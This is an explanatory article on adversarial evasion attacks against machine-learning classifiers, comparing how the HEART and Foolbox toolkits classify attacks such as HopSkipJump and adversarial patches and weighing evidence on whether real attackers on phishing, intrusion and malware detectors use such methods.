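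HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) adapts ART to test AI systems for the US Department of Defense. According to its introduction, it sorts attacks by whether they are physically realisable, by the type of change and by whether they are white-box or black-box. HEART's *Glossary* defines a black-box attacker as someone with little or no knowledge of the system, who may be able to query it. Like common usage, this definition doesn't specify what the attacker can see.

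The ambiguity is greatest for patches. HEART's *Patch Attack* page lists them as both white-box and black-box, and says an attacker can make one with access to "only the model's output". The available methods depend on whether that output is a list of scores or a single label, since Patch-RS needs the scores and GRAPHITE doesn't. Someone who runs a label-only service can't tell from this description whether a patch attack threatens their system.

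In HEART's definition, a "physically realisable" change is one that someone can produce in the real world, for example by printing or projecting it. The definition doesn't require the printed version to still fool the model.

An older version of Foolbox, another open-source library, has a more useful scheme. It divides most attacks into gradient-based, score-based and decision-based, and so names the output that each one requires. Its single-pixel attack is score-based, while HopSkipJump is decision-based. (The single-pixel attack in Foolbox is simpler than the one by Su and colleagues, since it only sets a pixel to its minimum or maximum value.)

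Even with the right attack, a tester has to check that it ran properly. HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* runs HopSkipJump on ten aerial pictures, with settings that allow only one random attempt to find a misclassified starting image, instead of ART's default of 100. The log contains eight messages that the program found no starting image and returned the original picture. Counting those pictures as having withstood the attack would overstate the model's robustness, because the attack never began on them.

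In every comparison that Chen and colleagues tabulated, the targeted version of HopSkipJump ended farther from the original picture than the untargeted one after the same number of queries. The same guide suggests that a targeted attack can sometimes be easier because its goal is better defined, but that is poor general advice for HopSkipJump.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make the best-known sceptical argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). The group included researchers from Meta and the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence. They argue there is abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, while academic papers concentrate on powerful algorithms.

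*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists how often various tactics appeared in 100 phishing pages supplied by a security company, whose commercial detector for fake login pages had missed them. The imitated company's name was in a different style on 25 pages and missing from 16, while 13 had no logo and 11 had a stretched one, which takes no optimisation algorithm to produce.

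Phishing detection is fairly close to image classification, since some detectors compare a page's appearance with that of the real brand. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that attackers mainly manipulate visible elements such as logos, pop-ups and login forms. It also tests computed changes to logos, but the researchers made those changes themselves.

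The 100 pages are limited evidence for two reasons. First, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to verify an attacker's strategy from the finished page. A missing logo might be a deliberate way to evade the detector or just careless work. Second, looking at screenshots works well for finding visible tactics but poorly for finding HopSkipJump, whose changes are often too faint to see.

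Another possible source is the collection of case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, though these should not be counted as crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews them together with well-known papers that call their attacks practical or real-world, and finds recurring problems. Some of the attacks would not achieve anything that a real attacker is likely to want. In others, academics attacked a simulated or even a real production system without malice, which proves that the attack is possible but not that anyone would bother to use it.

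*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as having failed to identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the same sceptical claim about systems that detect network intrusions, and adds that outsiders normally can't read such a system's gradients or query it. Because both papers rely on the same source, they aren't independent evidence that nothing had changed by 2026. The point about access also applies much less to a public image service, which exists to answer queries.

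An attacker who doesn't compute the model's gradient could still use the one-pixel attack or HopSkipJump, since neither requires it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar point about malware. Its main attack uses gradients, but an attacker without them could try random changes and keep the best one, much as Sparse-RS does with pixels.

The lack of reports is also weak evidence that nobody uses these methods. A successful evasion leaves only a wrong label, and classifiers often produce wrong labels without being attacked. Someone has to notice the error, work out that it was deliberate, recover the input and publish the case. If this happens for one attack in 1,000, the chance that 500 attacks leave no public record is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. If it happened for one attack in 20, the chance would be almost zero. Nobody knows the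 true rate, and it probably differs between the attacks. A garish sticker on a road sign is much easier to notice and photograph than a faint change to an uploaded file, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence about patches than about HopSkipJump.

Still, the phishing evidence does show that people with a reason to fool a detector succeeded with simple tricks. Difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason they didn't use something more elaborate, since HopSkipJump is free in several libraries and takes a few lines of code to run. More likely, they didn't need to. If so, the evidence reflects how weak the detectors were against simple tricks, and attackers could change their methods once those tricks stop working.
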